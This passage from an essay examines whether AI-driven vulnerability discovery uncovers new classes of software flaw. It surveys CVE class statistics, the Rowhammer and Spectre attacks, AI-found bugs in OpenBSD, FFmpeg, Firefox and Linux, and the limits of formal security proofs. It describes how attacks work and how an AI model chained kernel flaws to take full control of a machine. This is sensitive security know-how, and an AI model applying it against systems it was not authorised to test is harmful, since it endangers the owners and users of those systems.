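Memory corruption and injection, two old families of flaw, still account for about 40 percent of reported vulnerabilities. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared the class labels on 40,323 vulnerabilities published in 2026. Memory corruption made up 18.4 percent of the labels, and injection, which covers SQL injection and similar flaws, made up 23.0 percent. Elsewhere the same article gives 19.0 and 20.1 percent, which also total about 40 percent. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) puts memory-safety flaws at 17.3 percent of vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026.

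Much of the rest is hardly new either. MITRE's list also includes missing authorization, missing authentication and allocating resources without limits, which is the weakness that led to the tic-tac-toe crash. Attackers use the old classes too. Among the 25 weaknesses on the list, a relative of SQL injection had the most known cases of real exploitation, with 20. In this weakness, the operating system runs an outsider's text as a command.

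Known kinds of flaw persist partly because operating systems and web browsers contain many millions of lines of old C and C++, and rewriting them would be expensive and would introduce new mistakes. The time that checks take used to be another good reason, but Google found in 2024 that bounds checks in its standard C++ library slowed its services by only about 0.3 percent. Full verification is still far too laborious for most software. Also, the company that would have to pay for a remedy often isn't the one that suffers from the attack.

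So far this is the same ordinary weakness as in the case of Cheney's robots, where designers knew of a problem and accepted it. That explains why attackers succeed with old classes of flaw, but it doesn't show that they would have no attacks left if defenders applied every remedy they had.

### Rowhammer

People often present Rowhammer and Spectre as new classes of attack. Both broke assumptions on which almost all software depended.

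A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of bits, usually every 64 milliseconds. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in one row by opening a neighbouring row many times between two refreshes. They produced flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google used such flips to gain full control of a computer.

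Memory engineers had known about this kind of disturbance for decades. Kim and colleagues note that it already affected the Intel 1103, a memory chip from 1970, and Intel had applied for patents on countermeasures to disturbance between memory rows by 2012. Security researchers knew that flipped bits were dangerous. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel heated memory chips with a lamp and showed that a single random flip could break Java's protections about 70 percent of the time. But apparently nobody had warned in print that an attacker could cause the flips with software alone.

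So memory makers, at least, already knew about this class of failure. The remedies available in 2014 were partial. More frequent refreshing uses time and power, and error-correcting memory can repair one wrong bit in a group but not every combination of wrong bits. Programmers worked with a description of memory in which reading one address never changes the contents of another.

Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy that works without identifying the row under attack. Each time a program opens a row, the memory hardware refreshes each neighbour with a small probability *q*. The chance that a neighbour goes through *N* openings without a refresh is

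*(1 − q)ᴺ*

With *q* at 1 in 2,000 and the 139,000 openings that the most fragile module in their tests needed to fail, the chance is less than 1 in 10³⁰. By 2020, researchers had found newer chips that failed after fewer than 10,000 openings. At 10,000, the same setting leaves a chance of about 1 in 150, which does not protect against someone who can keep trying. The remedy still covers the whole class, but only if someone keeps measuring the chips and raises *q* as they become more fragile. Manufacturers mostly chose a different method, which tracks the rows that a program opens unusually often. In 2020 a research team bypassed it on 13 of 42 modules.

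### Spectre

Processors save time by working ahead. When a program reaches a fork that depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory, the processor starts on the more likely path. If the program needs the other path, the processor discards the results. But the discarded work has already changed the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory, and that affects how long later operations take. In January 2018 Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and others showed that an attacker could use these timing differences to learn a program's secret data.

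Researchers had long known about timing leaks by then. Butler Lampson wrote in 1973 about programs that leak information through their effects on a shared computer. Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a device takes to encrypt something can reveal the key, and by 2005 several researchers had used the cache to obtain keys. In 2006 Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee described how two cooperating programs could communicate through work that a processor does ahead of time.

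The standard remedy was to write programs whose running time and pattern of memory use don't depend on secrets. This would not have stopped Spectre in general, because it governs only the steps that a program takes, and Spectre leaks information through other steps that the processor takes.

Whether Spectre was new therefore depends on how broadly the class is defined. Timing leaks through shared hardware had been known for decades. But if flaws belong to the same class when they share a remedy, as proposed earlier, then leaks from work that the processor discards formed a new class in 2018, because the existing remedy didn't cover them. The channel was also missing from the official description of a processor, which gives the result of each instruction but omits discarded work. Under this narrower definition, Spectre meets all three conditions of the unknown-unknowns argument, which no simulator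 exploit clearly does.

On either reading, the older knowledge protected nobody. Mainstream processors had used speculative execution since the mid-1990s, and their makers sold them for over twenty years without a defence against Spectre, although Lampson's and Kocher's papers were famous in the field. Spectre can seem the obvious next step to someone reading those papers now, but a defence would have required someone to check whether a particular processor's discarded work left traces, and then to persuade its maker to accept a slower processor.

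Spectre is better evidence for the argument than any of the simulator exploits, but it was people who found it. Horn and Kocher discovered it independently within months of each other, so specialists could evidently recognise the class once they looked in the right place. Dealing with it took much longer, and researchers were still publishing new variants in 2023. The software defences also slowed some programs noticeably.

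### What AI systems have found in real software

AI systems now search for flaws in real software on a larger scale than they did in simulator experiments. Schneier on Security reports that in 2025 the company XBOW submitted over 1,000 new vulnerabilities within a few months, and Google's Big Sleep found dozens in open-source projects. The same essay says that teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, which almost certainly belonged to known classes. The teams also found 18 real flaws.

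The number of flaws found by AI grew quickly in 2026. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). These totals should be discounted somewhat. In September, Anthropic's records listed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among the findings Garrity compared, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as critical or high severity, but the software's maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high.

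*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed descriptions. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The program checked only one end of an input range, made a comparison that went wrong when a 32-bit number wrapped around, and wrote through a null pointer. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. A counter could outgrow the 16 bits reserved for it elsewhere, so an ordinary number could match the value that meant "none". People and automatic testing tools had missed both flaws, but each kind of error involved would have been familiar to a programmer in 1997, when Feldt's simulated aircraft stopped without effort.

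Larger samples show the same classes in different proportions. In a sample of 186 AI-found vulnerabilities, Verma gives memory corruption's share of the class labels as 50.1 percent in one passage and 57.7 percent in another, and injection's share as about 4 percent. *TitanCA* (2026) reports 203 flaws that developers confirmed and fixed. About half belong to classes on MITRE's list of 25, and the most common types include out-of-bounds reads and writes and integer overflow. *HoF-Bench* (2026) collects 95 flaws found by the company AISLE's systems. These flaws fall under 39 existing entries in MITRE's catalogue, and the most frequent are cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an outsider's text as code, and SQL injection.

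Verma concludes from the emphasis on memory corruption that AI systems are not simply "humans but faster". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) similarly finds that AI is changing the types of vulnerability being found. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports from Google's figures that half of the flaws AI probably found would let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. But this describes what an attacker gains from a flaw, not what caused it. Google largely attributes the difference in risk to where researchers point their tools.

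The choice of target probably also explains much of the difference in classes. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory safety partly because a standard tool can confirm such errors with almost no mistakes, and because their team knew the subject well. *HoF-Bench* includes four projects written in languages for web applications, and web flaws head its list.

None of these reports identifies a new class of flaw. Beauceron Security's *Claude Mythos signals a new era in AI-driven security* (2026) comes closest to an explicit verdict. In it, the company's David Shipley says that a skilled human could have found all 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in Firefox. This is one expert's opinion, and his company sells security services. His claim is also more about the ability to find flaws than about the classes they belong to.

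Class labels can't show whether a flaw is of a new kind, because whoever files a report normally has to choose from the existing entries, so a new kind would at first go under the nearest old one. MITRE added entries specifically for leaks from discarded processor work in 2024, six years after Spectre. The search methods are also more likely to find familiar flaws, as Wuji's automatic checks were. Carlini and colleagues report many flaws of logic, where a program does something its rules forbid without any low-level error, but for these they no longer had a near-perfect method of confirmation.

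Carlini and colleagues found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. These came from ordinary oversights in the programs that carry out the encryption, and the underlying mathematics remained intact. Something new might have come from a mathematical advance, which could break many systems at once.

### What a proof of security covers

Someone who proves that a program is secure first builds a model of it, which lists the states the program can be in and what an outsider can observe. One common property says that secrets must not affect those observations. Write *s ~ t* if two starting states look the same to the outsider, even though the secrets in them differ. The program is secure in this sense if, for every *s* and *t*,

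*if s ~ t, then run(s) ~ run(t)*

where *run* gives the state after the program has finished. Everything depends on what the symbol ~ compares. Suppose a program reads a medical file and always prints "done", but takes one second if the patient is healthy and two if the patient is ill. If ~ compares only the printed text, the program satisfies the property and the proof is correct. If ~ also compares running times, the proof fails, and the programmer learns about the leak.

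The seL4 team published a proof of this kind in 2013 and stated that it left out timing. Their proofs also assume that the hardware works as specified. Spectre could still leak data from a processor running seL4, but this contradicted none of the theorems. A bit flipped by Rowhammer would violate the assumption about hardware.

The gap can also lie in the software. In 2005 researchers proved that when a device and a router agree on a key using WPA2, a security standard for Wi-Fi, the key stays secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a serious flaw in WPA2 that didn't contradict the proof. The key stayed secret, but a device could start over with the same key, which weakened the encryption. The proof had not modelled when a device starts using its key.

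Proofs hold up very well within the models they assume. Also in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software, errors in the specifications and faults in the verification tools, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered. A defender should expect this pattern if the mathematics is sound and people choose what it covers.

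Memory-safe languages don't prevent every memory-corruption flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe one in a program that keeps customers apart on a shared computer and was written in a memory-safe language. Such a program has to control hardware, so parts of it must bypass the language's protections, and the flaw was in one of those parts. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a memory-corruption flaw in Java itself. Java is memory-safe, but much of the software that runs Java programs is written in C++. Memory corruption is one of the oldest classes of flaw, and the designers of both systems had chosen the standard remedy for it.

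### Attacking a well-designed system

These boundaries matter more as a system gets safer. Imagine a system with 1,000 flaws, of which 990 belong to classes with a known remedy and 10 run through channels that nobody has modelled. The unmodelled flaws are 1 percent of the total. If defenders remove 99 percent of the familiar flaws, about 10 of those remain, and the unmodelled flaws become about half of the total. Whatever the figures, remedies for known classes make a system safer while raising the share of its remaining flaws that lie outside those classes.

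Most AI-found vulnerabilities on record come from software that is still early in this process. Even a very capable attacker has little reason to look for new kinds of flaw when old ones are plentiful, so the record is weak evidence of what the same attacker would do against a system without the old ones. Today's figures therefore understate how much someone defending such a system should worry about unmodelled channels.

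Protection also depends on whether a defence makes an attack impossible or only laborious. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that only make attacks laborious to weaken, because a language model can work through tedious steps quickly and run as many copies at once. They found that Linux's layers of protection stopped Mythos from exploiting the kernel flaws it could trigger over a network, even after several thousand scans. But when Mythos started with a user's access to the machine, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases. Even a defence meant to make an attack impossible fails if the secrecy or physical separation it relies on is lost. Carlini and colleagues count the random placement of the kernel in memory as a hard barrier, but Mythos got round it with flaws that revealed the kernel's location.

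Strong separation between the parts of a system can stop even skilled attackers. In a DARPA programme in the mid-2010s, professional hackers spent six weeks attacking an unmanned helicopter whose computer used the seL4 kernel. They started with access to one part of its software but could not break into the parts that flew the aircraft. The designers may still have missed a route between those parts that human hackers could not find in six weeks.
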